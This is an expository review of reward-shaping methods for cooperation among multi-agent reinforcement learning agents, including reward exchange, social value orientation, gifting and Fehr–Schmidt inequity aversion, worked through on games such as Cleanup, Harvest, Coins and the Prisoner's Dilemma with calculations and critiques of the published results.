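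Guo and colleagues attribute the Clean Up result to easier credit assignment, and a rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose seven agents' rewards vary independently and have equal variance. At ratio $\rho$, the variance of one agent's training reward is $1 + 6\rho^2$ times the variance of a single agent's reward. An action's effect on the agent's own reward counts in full, but its effect on other agents' rewards is multiplied by $\rho$. The table shows how many episodes the agent needs to detect each effect, as a multiple of the number a selfish agent needs to detect an equal change in its own reward.

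| Ratio | Effect on its own reward | Effect on others' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |

Partial sharing makes it easier to learn actions that benefit the agent itself and harder to learn actions that benefit others. Clean Up needs both, because somebody has to clean and the group also needs agents that are good at collecting apples. Agents learn to collect faster when their own apples make up more of their reward. In Gift Refinement, nearly all the extra reward comes from giving tokens away. An agent that gives a token away can easily detect its own loss, but the larger gain goes to another agent.

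Guo and colleagues attribute the Gift Refinement result to a particularly strong incentive to free-ride, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. When an agent gives away a token, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so the giver's training reward, measured in units of its own reward, changes by $3\rho - 1$. This is positive for any ratio above 1/3, so the agents already had a reason to give at 0.5 and 0.75, yet they did much worse than with the team reward. They may have had trouble learning that giving increased their training reward, because the gain per token is only 0.5 at a ratio of 0.5, compared with 2 under full sharing, and it may arrive much later, when the recipient uses the tokens.

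The results in Coins fit the arithmetic better. Taking the partner's coin gives the agent 1 and the partner -2, so the agent no longer benefits once the ratio reaches 0.5, or a lower ratio if the partner would otherwise have collected the coin. Returns rose from 93 at a ratio of 0.25 to 162 at 0.5, and hardly changed at higher ratios.

For each game, Guo and colleagues recommend the smallest ratio that gives at least 95% of the best return. By this rule, Coop Mining needs a ratio of only 0.25, while the open Harvest map needs a full team reward. But at a ratio of 0.75, the return on the open map was only a few apples below the cutoff, well within the spread of the results.

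### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's, and they express it as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such an angle. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, agent $i$'s reward angle is

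$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^*$ and learns from

$$r_i - w\,|\theta^* - \theta_i|,$$

where $w$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty depends on how the group's reward is divided, not on its size. An agent with a target of 90° that earns nothing avoids the penalty equally well whether the others eat one apple each or ten.

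In a second version, from *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) train each agent on $r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$. Apart from a constant factor, this is reward exchange with $\tan\theta = (1-s)/s$. Cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma then requires an angle of just over 18°. A team reward corresponds to 45° with two agents but 76° with five, because $\bar r_{-i}$ then averages over four other agents. In a group of five, an agent at 45° counts each other agent's reward only a quarter as much as its own.

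McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on the penalty version and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the collective return and the equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Target angles | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
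|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The populations of pure altruists had high returns but divided them very unequally. Every agent aimed to increase the others' rewards, which still required some agents to eat apples. A few specialised in this, while most did the cooperative work.

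McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations avoid this problem. The evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it looks. They didn't train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the good results around 75° may come from the angle rather than the variation. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and diverse populations, varying the targets made little difference compared with the spread between runs. Among the diverse populations, a wider variety of targets helped somewhat in Harvest when the average angle was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

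Guo and colleagues also tested the penalty version, and its results again differed between Clean Up and Gift Refinement. With a target of 90°, agents had a return of 1,411 in Clean Up, compared with 970 under the team reward, but only 228 in Gift Refinement, compared with 505. Altruistic agents also did worse than agents with the team reward on the open Harvest map (255 against 420), partly because they left apples for others to eat.

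### Letting agents set the shares

A designer can let the agents adjust $s$ while they learn instead of choosing it by experiment. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), the agents aim to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss (negative reward) at its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Calculating this ratio exactly is impractical in a large game, so each agent uses an estimate based on how its own loss has changed during recent training.

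Each agent controls how its own loss is divided among the group, and the shares must add up to 1. At first every agent keeps all of its loss. It then makes a small random change to its shares and trains with the new ones for a while. If its loss rises during that time, it moves the shares in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. A penalty discourages it from moving far from self-interest.

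Gemp and colleagues report better outcomes for the group and for each agent in several dilemmas, including a road network in which drivers who each choose their own fastest route slow everyone down. But the penalty that keeps agents close to self-interest can stop them from sharing enough. Willis and colleagues point out that D3C fell short of the total that the best cooperative policies achieve in the longer games.

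*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can change the shares at every time step. It is designed for networks such as traffic lights, where an agent's reward depends mainly on its neighbours. Each agent has two policies. The sharing policy sets what fraction of its reward the agent keeps and what fraction it gives each neighbour, and it learns to raise the total reward for the whole network. The action policy chooses the agent's ordinary actions and learns from the agent's reward after sharing.

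In one test, Yi and colleagues put two agents in a corridor with a goal at each end and another in the middle. The agents start on either side of the middle goal, which is closer to each of them than the end goals. If both go for the middle, only one gets the reward of 1, so each averages about 0.5. If each walks to its own end, both get nearly 1. Selfish learners both went for the middle. Yi and colleagues report that agents that learned to share rewards did better than existing methods in the social dilemmas they tested and in traffic control.

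In D3C, an agent changes its shares in response to its own losses, so the agent could in principle belong to an independent owner. Yi and colleagues' sharing policies serve the group from the start, so they suit a designer who has already decided that the agents should maximise the total reward.

### Gifts, incentives and shares in other agents

Agents can also reward one another for particular actions. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), each agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to give away a fixed amount of reward. The amount the others gain is subtracted from the giver's reward.

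In a game played only once, a gift can't influence what the recipient has already chosen, so whatever the others do, an agent earns more by taking the same action without the gift. Wang and colleagues prove that nobody gives at equilibrium and that adding gifts doesn't change the equilibria in which each agent sticks to one action. Even with gifts, mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

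Gifts can still help during training if a game already has a good equilibrium. Wang and colleagues tested this in Stag Hunts where both hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. A gift was worth 10, enough to cover a partner's loss from hunting alone. The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with all agents hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
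|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter loses 10 | 0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, lone hunter loses 6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, lone hunter loses 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was risky, but about four in five runs still failed even in the two-player games. When the risk was low, gifts slightly worsened the results, probably because the agents had more actions to explore.

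Yi and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses learned incentives, a more deliberate form of gift. Each agent learns a function that sets how much reward it gives the others. The gifts are meant to change what the recipients learn, so that the giver gets more reward in the long run. This is flexible, but an agent has to work out a suitable gift for every situation, whereas reward exchange needs only one decision before the game starts.

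Another proposal is a market in which agents buy shares in one another's future rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 no longer gains by defecting if it owns more than a quarter of player 2's reward and has sold the same fraction of its own. Willis and colleagues consider this the closest alternative to their own method. Unlike their method, it requires buyers and sellers to agree on a price, for which they must estimate what a share will be worth.

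### Real transfers and training rewards

In a simulator, it makes no difference whether an agent really hands over part of its reward or the designer just changes the number it learns from. The distinction matters when the agents have different owners. A company that trains all its own robots can share rewards inside the learning algorithm, without anyone else's agreement. If the robots belonged to competing firms, each firm would earn more by quietly training its robot only on that robot's own reward.

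A real transfer changes what the owners themselves receive, so even a selfish owner wants its agent to cooperate. But the agreement has to be binding, because every owner would prefer to accept the others' shares and keep its own. Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, blockchain contracts that run automatically, or programs that inspect one another before they play. The owners also need a currency that they all value equally. The 2025 paper by Willis and colleagues gives the example of fishing nations that exchange part of their profits, so that each has less to gain from overfishing and more to gain from healthy stocks elsewhere.

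Owners won't always sign an agreement to share rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 without an agreement and 3 with one, so both should accept. In Chicken, a player that expects its partner to give way can hope for 4 without an agreement but only 3 with one, so it may have reason to refuse. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that no mechanism can always achieve the best total, balance its budget, get agents to join voluntarily and give them reason to follow its rules, and their own mechanism guarantees only a balanced budget.

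The transfers also determine who profits. Suppose seven Clean Up agents each keep a quarter of their rewards and split the rest equally among the others. If six of them collect 100 apples each while the seventh cleans, each harvester gives 12.5 apples to every other agent, so the cleaner receives 75 and each harvester ends up with 87.5. If rewards were shared only during training, the cleaner's owner would get nothing.

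Different sets of transfers can support the same behaviour but divide the rewards differently. Willis and colleagues take a Prisoner's Dilemma and triple player 1's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation pays 9 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If each player gives half of its reward to the other, both cooperate and end up with 6. Player 1 might reasonably object to losing a third of its reward. It needs to give player 2 only an eighteenth of its reward to make cooperation worthwhile for player 2, but it can't keep the rest of that half, because then it would gain by defecting. Willis and colleagues suggest paying the rest, worth 4, to a neutral third party that divides it only among players who cooperated. The final split could then be 8 and 4.

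## Making agents averse to unequal rewards

Under reward exchange, every agent gains something when another agent eats an apple. Inequity aversion instead lowers an agent's training reward when it earns more or less than the others. This penalty is equivalent to sharing for an agent that is ahead of one other agent, but closer to rivalry for an agent that is behind.

### The Fehr–Schmidt model

The formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share money in some experiments and act selfishly in others. If player $i$ earns $x_i$, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) is

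$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The first sum adds up how far the player is behind everyone who earns more, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for this. The second adds up how far the player is ahead of everyone who earns less, and $\beta$ sets that penalty. Dividing by $n-1$ stops the penalties from growing with group size. Gaps between two other players don't affect the player's penalties.

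A player that is ahead of one other player and has $\beta = 0.5$ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At $\beta = 1$, it is willing to throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they require $\beta$ to be below 1. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$, but they assume it is at least as large as $\beta$, so that being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead. A player that is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the leader at least $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ dollars, which is 2 dollars at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.25 at $\alpha = 4$.

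With two players, rearranging the formula gives

$$U_i = \begin{cases}(1-\beta)\,x_i + \beta\,x_j & \text{if } i \text{ is ahead,}\\ (1+\alpha)\,x_i - \alpha\,x_j & \text{if } i \text{ is behind.}\end{cases}$$

The top line is reward exchange with $s = 1-\beta$. In the bottom line, the other player's reward counts negatively, so a player that is behind benefits when the leader loses reward.

### Evidence from people

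In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and under 4% were below 20%. People often rejected low offers. In the model, a responder rejects any share below $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, which is a third of the money at $\alpha = 1$, because rejecting the offer makes the two payoffs equal, even though both are zero.

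People behave differently when proposers have to compete. In one experiment, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt show that their model predicts this however much the players dislike inequality. No proposer can prevent an unequal result, since someone else will make the winning offer, so each might as well try to win. Similarly, an agent in Harvest can't save the last apple in a patch by leaving it if another agent will take it.

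Punishment gives individuals a way to prevent inequality. In public goods experiments, each person can keep some money or put it into a fund that benefits the whole group. By the final round, 73% of people contributed nothing. When people in another experiment could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything they had. Fehr and Schmidt used ultimatum game results to estimate how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary among people. From these estimates, they predicted that only about 2.6% of groups of four could sustain contributions in a typical game without punishment, compared with 61% with it.

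Later estimates support aversion to inequality but not all of the model's assumptions. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for $\alpha$ and 0.33 for $\beta$. The estimates varied widely, and $\alpha$ was larger than $\beta$ in only about 40% of the pairs. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a broader review, concludes that purely selfish people are a minority, although some of the others are better described as altruistic than as averse to inequality.

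### Homo egualis agents

Computer scientists were applying these ideas to learning agents long before deep reinforcement learning. They called such an agent *homo egualis*, in contrast to the selfish *homo economicus* of economic theory. *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing* (Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé, 2003) used these agents in a job-scheduling game with several equilibria, some of which favour one player over another. The agents learned to alternate between the equilibria, which evened out their payoffs over time. To do this, they only had to occasionally share how well they were doing.

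de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, put the formula directly into the learning signal. In their two-player ultimatum game, the proposer learned how much of 100 units to keep, while the responder followed a fixed rule and rejected any offer that gave it negative utility. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs with $\alpha = 0.6$.

| $\beta$ | Can the responder reject? | Predicted split | Learned split |
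|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 0.3 | no | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.3 | yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |

A proposer with a high $\beta$ shared equally even when the responder could not reject its offer, while one with a low $\beta$ shared only when the responder could, and then gave just enough to avoid rejection.

The method also worked with up to 100 agents after some changes to the learning rule, but the agents in these runs started from an equal split. The researchers tried other starting points too, but only ones that every agent would accept, because an agent whose offers are always rejected has nothing to learn from. Each game was also limited to a single decision, after which everyone's payoff was known.

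### A second equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The payoffs are equal in both cases, so there is no penalty. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. The defector's training reward is then $4 - 4\beta$, and the cooperator's is $-4\alpha$.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when $3 \ge 4 - 4\beta$, which means $\beta \ge 1/4$. If the partner defects, cooperating gives $-4\alpha$ and defecting gives 1, so defecting is better whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation becomes a second one if $\beta$ is large enough, though Fehr and Schmidt note that this must be true for both players. If only one player's $\beta$ is large enough, mutual defection is the only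 equilibrium.

The next table compares inequity aversion with a matching amount of reward exchange. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close to the human averages, and $s$ is set to $1 - \beta$.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Inequity aversion ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.3$) | Reward exchange ($s = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −2 | 1.2 |
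| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

Reward exchange and inequity aversion give Player 1 different training rewards only when it cooperates and its partner defects. Under reward exchange, Player 1 then receives part of the defector's reward of 4, which makes cooperating better than defecting even against a defector. An inequity-averse player receives none of that reward and also incurs a penalty.

In the terms used earlier, the penalty removes greed as a motive for defecting but increases fear, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Whether learners cooperate then depends on what they expect of each other. Player 1 should cooperate only if the chance that its partner cooperates is at least

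$$p^* = \frac{1+4\alpha}{4\alpha+4\beta}.$$

With the values in the table, this is 94%. Two learners that start by choosing at random would therefore move toward defection, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. They would move toward cooperation only if $\beta$ exceeded $\alpha$ by more than one half, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out by assuming that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$. If the agents can't punish each other, any penalty for being behind makes cooperation harder to reach in this game.

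Larger groups need a higher $\beta$. With $n$ players, a lone defector is ahead of each of the others by $1 + 3/(n-1)$, so cooperating with cooperators is best when

$$\beta \ge \frac{n-1}{n+2}.$$

This is the same fraction of its reward that an agent has to give away under reward exchange, which is 0.25 with two agents, 0.57 with five and 0.75 with ten. Larger groups are also fragile. In a group of five, one selfish member is enough to make the other four defect if $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$ for each of them. A cooperator would earn less than the selfish member, and its dislike of that outweighs its reluctance to get ahead of the other three by defecting.

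The order of play matters too. Suppose player 2 has $\beta = 0.3$ and chooses after seeing what player 1 did. Player 2 will copy player 1's choice, so player 1 earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and cooperates even if it is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people who move first cooperate much more often than people who choose simultaneously. Agents in games like Harvest can also watch and respond to one another, so they may cooperate more than the one-shot table implies.

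### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In a game with many steps, agents eat apples at different steps. Suppose two agents take turns, each eating one apple every second step. If the formula compares only the current step's rewards, each agent is behind by 1 on half of the steps. Now suppose one agent never eats and the other still eats every second step. The agent that never eats is also behind by 1 on half of the steps, so its penalty for being behind is the same as in the first case, although only the second case is unfair.

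Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an early version of the paper that set the rules for Cleanup and Harvest, solved this by comparing running totals that fade over time. In slightly simplified notation, each agent $j$ has a total

$$e_j^t = d\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $r_j^t$ is its environment reward at step $t$, and $d$ is a decay factor a little below 1. Agent $i$ then learns from

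$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0).$$

With $d = 0.95$, two agents that take turns have totals of about 10.3 and 9.7, and each is behind by only 0.26 when averaged over all steps. An agent that never eats is behind by about 10. The agents can also observe everyone's totals, so they can tell who is ahead.

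For a single step of Cleanup, suppose that two agents have been cleaning and have totals of 0, while three have been eating and have totals of 10. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With both penalties switched on, each cleaner is behind three agents, and its penalty is

$$\frac{5}{4}(10+10+10) = 37.5.$$

Each eater is ahead of two agents, and its penalty is

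$$\frac{0.05}{4}(10+10) = 0.25.$$

The full penalty for eating an apple is larger than the 0.25 deducted at that step, which leaves the eater with $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The apple stays in the eater's total, and the penalty recurs at every step until the total has faded. If all totals are 0, one agent eats an apple, and nobody eats anything afterwards, that agent's penalties add up to $\beta/(1-d)$. The last column of the table discounts later penalties at $\gamma = 0.99$, as a learning agent would.

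| Decay factor $d$ | Steps until the total halves | Sum of penalties for one apple | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5 | 2.5 |

At a decay factor of 0.95, the penalties cancel most of the reward from the apple, even though $\beta$ is only 0.05. At 0.99 they outweigh it, so the agent would do better to leave the apple uneaten even if nobody else benefited. Fehr and Schmidt considered this behaviour implausible in people. The decay factor therefore matters as much as $\beta$, which is hard to interpret without it.

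Repetition increases the penalty for being behind in the same way. At $d = 0.95$, each apple that a neighbour eats lowers the discounted training reward of an agent with a lower total by about 21, while eating an apple itself would add only 1. These agents are much more averse to being behind than most people are. Their $\alpha$ is 100 times their $\beta$, while the average human values in Nunnari and Pozzi differ by a factor of about 1.4.

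### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues informally call the penalty for being ahead "guilt" and the penalty for being behind "envy". They tested the penalties separately in groups of five agents, and each penalty worked mainly in one of the two games.

| | Penalty for being ahead | Penalty for being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, if most agents have it | No improvement |
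| Harvest | Small improvement when all five have it | Large improvement, even when only one of five has it |

In Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples than selfish learners did. Hughes and colleagues argue that cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce this penalty, since it produces apples for others to eat. An agent could also reduce the penalty by eating less. That alone would reduce what it gives up by cleaning, when penalties cancel most of an apple's value.

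The penalty for being behind did not help agents in Cleanup. According to the researchers, an agent with this penalty can fine free-riders, but fines don't make cleaning itself more attractive. The formula suggests that the penalty also discourages cleaning, because a cleaner falls further behind when its work produces an apple that another agent eats. At $\alpha = 5$, the resulting penalty could easily exceed anything the cleaner gains from the apples it eats later.

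In Harvest, where agents need to hold back, the penalty for being ahead gave only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues think the signal is too noisy because it depends on the apples' exact positions, which change quickly.

The penalty for being behind worked much better because it gave agents a reason to use the fining beam. A selfish agent never gains directly from a fine, but an envious agent does. Take the same totals as before, with two agents at 0 and three at 10. If one of the agents at 0 fines an eater, its own total falls by 1 to −1 and the eater's falls by 50 to −40. Two eaters are now ahead of it by 11, and the other agent at 0 is ahead by 1, so its penalty is

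$$\frac{5}{4}(11+11+1) = 28.75.$$

This is 8.75 less than before, in exchange for a loss of 1, and the benefit continues over the following steps. The fined agent learns to avoid whatever led to the fine.

A single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Fehr and Schmidt's theory allows for this, since they prove that one player who cares enough about inequality can get a whole group to contribute, if that player is willing to cooperate and loses little enough by punishing. In a group of five, if the punisher loses one fiftieth of what the target loses, the enforcer's $\alpha$ only has to exceed about 0.09. The proof concerns a one-shot game with adjustable fines, so it applies only loosely to Harvest. But it does suggest that one enforcer was enough partly because it lost little reward by using the fining beam, and not just because its $\alpha$ was unusually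 high.

The fines reduced the group's return, since ten hits in an episode cancel the value of 510 apples. The group still had a higher collective return than selfish learners, but Hughes and colleagues call this cooperation grossly inefficient and compare it to laboratory experiments in which people spend heavily on punishing one another. The result also depends on the beam, because without it an envious agent in Harvest could reduce its penalty only by eating faster, which would harm the apples further.

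In Cleanup, agents penalized for being ahead avoided this waste, but only when most of the group had the penalty. If only one or two had it, they would clean while the others ate. A reviewer pointed out to Hughes and colleagues that this penalty makes an agent easy to exploit when its designer doesn't control the others.

### Three games with a button

Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their agents resembled people in simpler situations. They built three two-player games in which the players sit in separate rooms and one can press a button.

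| Game | Starting position | What the button does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | The player with the button has all the apples | Gives the other player all the apples not yet eaten |
| Give apples | The player with the button has twice as many apples as the other | Adds apples to the other player's room at no cost |
| Take apples | The player with the button has half as many apples as the other | Removes the other player's uneaten apples |

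Selfish agents had no reason to press any of these buttons, and they didn't. Agents with the penalty for being ahead pressed significantly more often in the first two games, even though doing so in Dictate apples could only reduce their own environment reward. Agents with the penalty for being behind pressed the button in Take apples, which narrowed the reward gap without raising their own reward.

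In the dictator game, the laboratory version of Dictate apples, people give away about 20% of the money on average, according to Fehr and Charness. The agents' behaviour goes in the same direction, which is expected because their training rewards penalise inequality. These games confirm that the agents learned what their training rewards encouraged, which is useful to know before interpreting their behaviour in Cleanup and Harvest. But the games are weak evidence that people cooperate because they dislike inequality.

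### Does the penalty give early warning?

The most ambitious claim about inequity aversion is that it helps agents learn about distant consequences. The damage from overharvesting or free-riding appears late, but inequality appears as soon as one agent takes too much. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe the penalty as an early warning system. This is the main conclusion of *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues, 2018).

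To test the idea, Hughes and colleagues delivered the penalties late. In Cleanup, delaying the penalty for being ahead removed its benefit. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind led to effective policing only if it arrived while others were overharvesting. A delay should have mattered less if the penalties worked only by changing an agent's total reward over an episode, since the agent would still incur them.

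This shows that timing matters, but not that the penalties help agents learn about distant harm. Any training signal is harder to learn from when it arrives late. A reward of 1 for each piece of waste cleaned would probably fail too if it arrived hundreds of steps later, and that failure wouldn't show that the reward had worked as a warning. A more direct test would keep the penalty the same and vary how long the damage takes to appear, for example by making apples respond to waste sooner or later. If the early-warning explanation is right, inequity aversion should help most when the damage is slow and hardly at all when it is immediate.

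A warning would probably not be enough, because even agents that understood the distant consequences perfectly would have a reason to free-ride in Cleanup. The Schelling diagrams plot returns over whole episodes, and an agent still gets a higher return by leaving the cleaning to others. Inequity aversion must therefore also change which behavior is most rewarding for the agent, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there are no distant consequences.

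The warning is also unreliable because it depends on inequality, not damage. If five Harvest agents strip a patch together and eat ten apples each, none of them incurs a penalty because their totals are equal. If two Cleanup agents specialise in cleaning and eat little, the three eaters incur a penalty at every step, even if this division of labour is the best one for the group. The penalty is useful only when the agents that fall behind are the ones cooperating. This is often true in Cleanup and Harvest, since agents that clean or hold back eat fewer apples for a while.

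Hughes and colleagues used a small group reward to train the cleaners for their Schelling diagram, which suggests that agents can learn to clean without inequity aversion. They didn't test whether this reward would work as well as the penalty when every agent could free-ride. SocialJax later showed that team rewards and reward exchange can both solve its version of the game, so a designer who controls all the agents has simpler options. A reviewer of Hughes and colleagues' paper raised this point in 2018, asking why such a designer wouldn't optimise the joint reward. Another reviewer thought the results looked cherry-picked from certain games and settings, but raised the paper's score after reading the researchers' reply.

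In the published version's title, inequity aversion "improves cooperation" in these dilemmas rather than "resolves" them. The more modest claim seems right, because the evidence comes from two games and a different penalty was useful in each. For a new game, a designer would have to work out whether cooperation means contributing or holding back, whether agents can punish one another, and how quickly the totals should decay. Comparing totals also assumes that agents have similar opportunities to earn and can see what the others receive. Later researchers have had to modify the method for cases where this isn't true.

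Some recent work builds fairness into the training objective instead of adding penalties at each step. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an objective that can give more weight to agents with low returns (its α is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's). Its algorithms divided rewards significantly more equally in versions of Cleanup and Harvest while keeping the total high. The paper proves that training improves steadily and converges toward a Nash equilibrium, but only for a class of games it calls positive Markov games.

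## Unequal agents and hidden rewards

Inequity aversion treats an agent with a low running total of rewards as one that has probably been cleaning or holding back, which makes sense only if the agents are alike. It also requires every agent to know what every other agent earns at each step. Both assumptions hold in the standard versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where an apple is worth 1 to everyone and the simulator can report every agent's rewards to the others, but they often fail elsewhere.

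### Why a low earner may turn on a high earner

Suppose two agents each eat one apple per step and neither takes too much, but an apple is worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to the other. With $\alpha = 5$, the low earner's training reward for a single step is

$$0.5 - 5 \times (1.5 - 0.5) = -4.5.$$

Its partner has done nothing wrong, but the low earner can improve its own training reward by harming it:

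| What the low earner does | Own reward | Partner's reward | Low earner's training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats its apple | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| Stops its partner from eating, and eats nothing itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Harming a rival benefits an agent here whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5, barely more than the human average of 0.47. In versions of Harvest with a time-out beam, one hit removes a rival for 25 steps, so harming a rival is beneficial at a much lower $\alpha$.

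The penalty can also make defection more tempting. In an example from *Fairness over Equality*, the rewards are years in prison, and player 2 has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If player 1 cooperates, defecting takes one year off player 2's sentence and adds two years to player 1's. This narrows the gap between them from 5 years to 2, so an inequity-averse player 2 gains $1 + 3\alpha$ by defecting, which is 16 at $\alpha = 5$. Player 1 is still ahead when player 2 exploits it, so it incurs a penalty for being ahead on top of its longer sentence.

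### What happened in Harvest and Coins

*Fairness over Equality* trains agents with unequal rewards in two games. In Harvest, five of the ten agents get 0.5 per apple and the other five get 1.5. Coins has one agent of each kind, and when an agent loses a coin to its partner, the high earner loses 3 and the low earner loses 1. The paper compares selfish agents, inequity-averse agents (with $\alpha = 3$ in Harvest), and agents with a 45° target for social value orientation, which penalises any departure from equal rewards.

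In Harvest, the inequity-averse low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty. But the penalty formula alone doesn't explain it, since an agent that doesn't eat falls further behind. Perhaps the penalties varied so much with what the others ate that the low earners could no longer detect the effect of their own actions.

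Low earners with a social value orientation kept moving but attacked the high earners. Both kinds of agent hit others equally often, yet the high earners spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low earners were targeting them.

In the game Coins, selfish agents picked up coins of both colours and averaged a return of about zero. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, though less from the high earner.

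Inequity aversion also had a drawback when agents differed in ability. When five of the ten Harvest agents had a wider beam but all ten earned the same reward per apple, it raised returns and reduced time-outs but widened the gap between the two kinds of agent.

### Three repairs

The first repair is to compare each agent with its own past. If $e_i$ is agent $i$'s running total, the penalty uses

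$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals that the agent has had so far. An agent near its own best then counts as well off, however little it earns per apple. In the prison example, both players score 0.67 if they cooperate, so neither incurs a penalty. A lone defector scores 1 and its partner 0.

The second fix multiplies each agent's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a weight specific to that agent. The researchers argue that an agent with more influence on the game should have a stronger reason to consider others. In Harvest, they used a weight of 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners. In Coins, they used 4 and 12.

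In the third, an agent learns another's normalised total only when that other agent is in view. For agents out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see.

With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in Coins collected only their own coins. In Harvest, both kinds of agent kept harvesting and fired less. The changes also stopped agents with a social value orientation from making targeted attacks. Local information appeared to be enough, since news about distant agents spread quickly.

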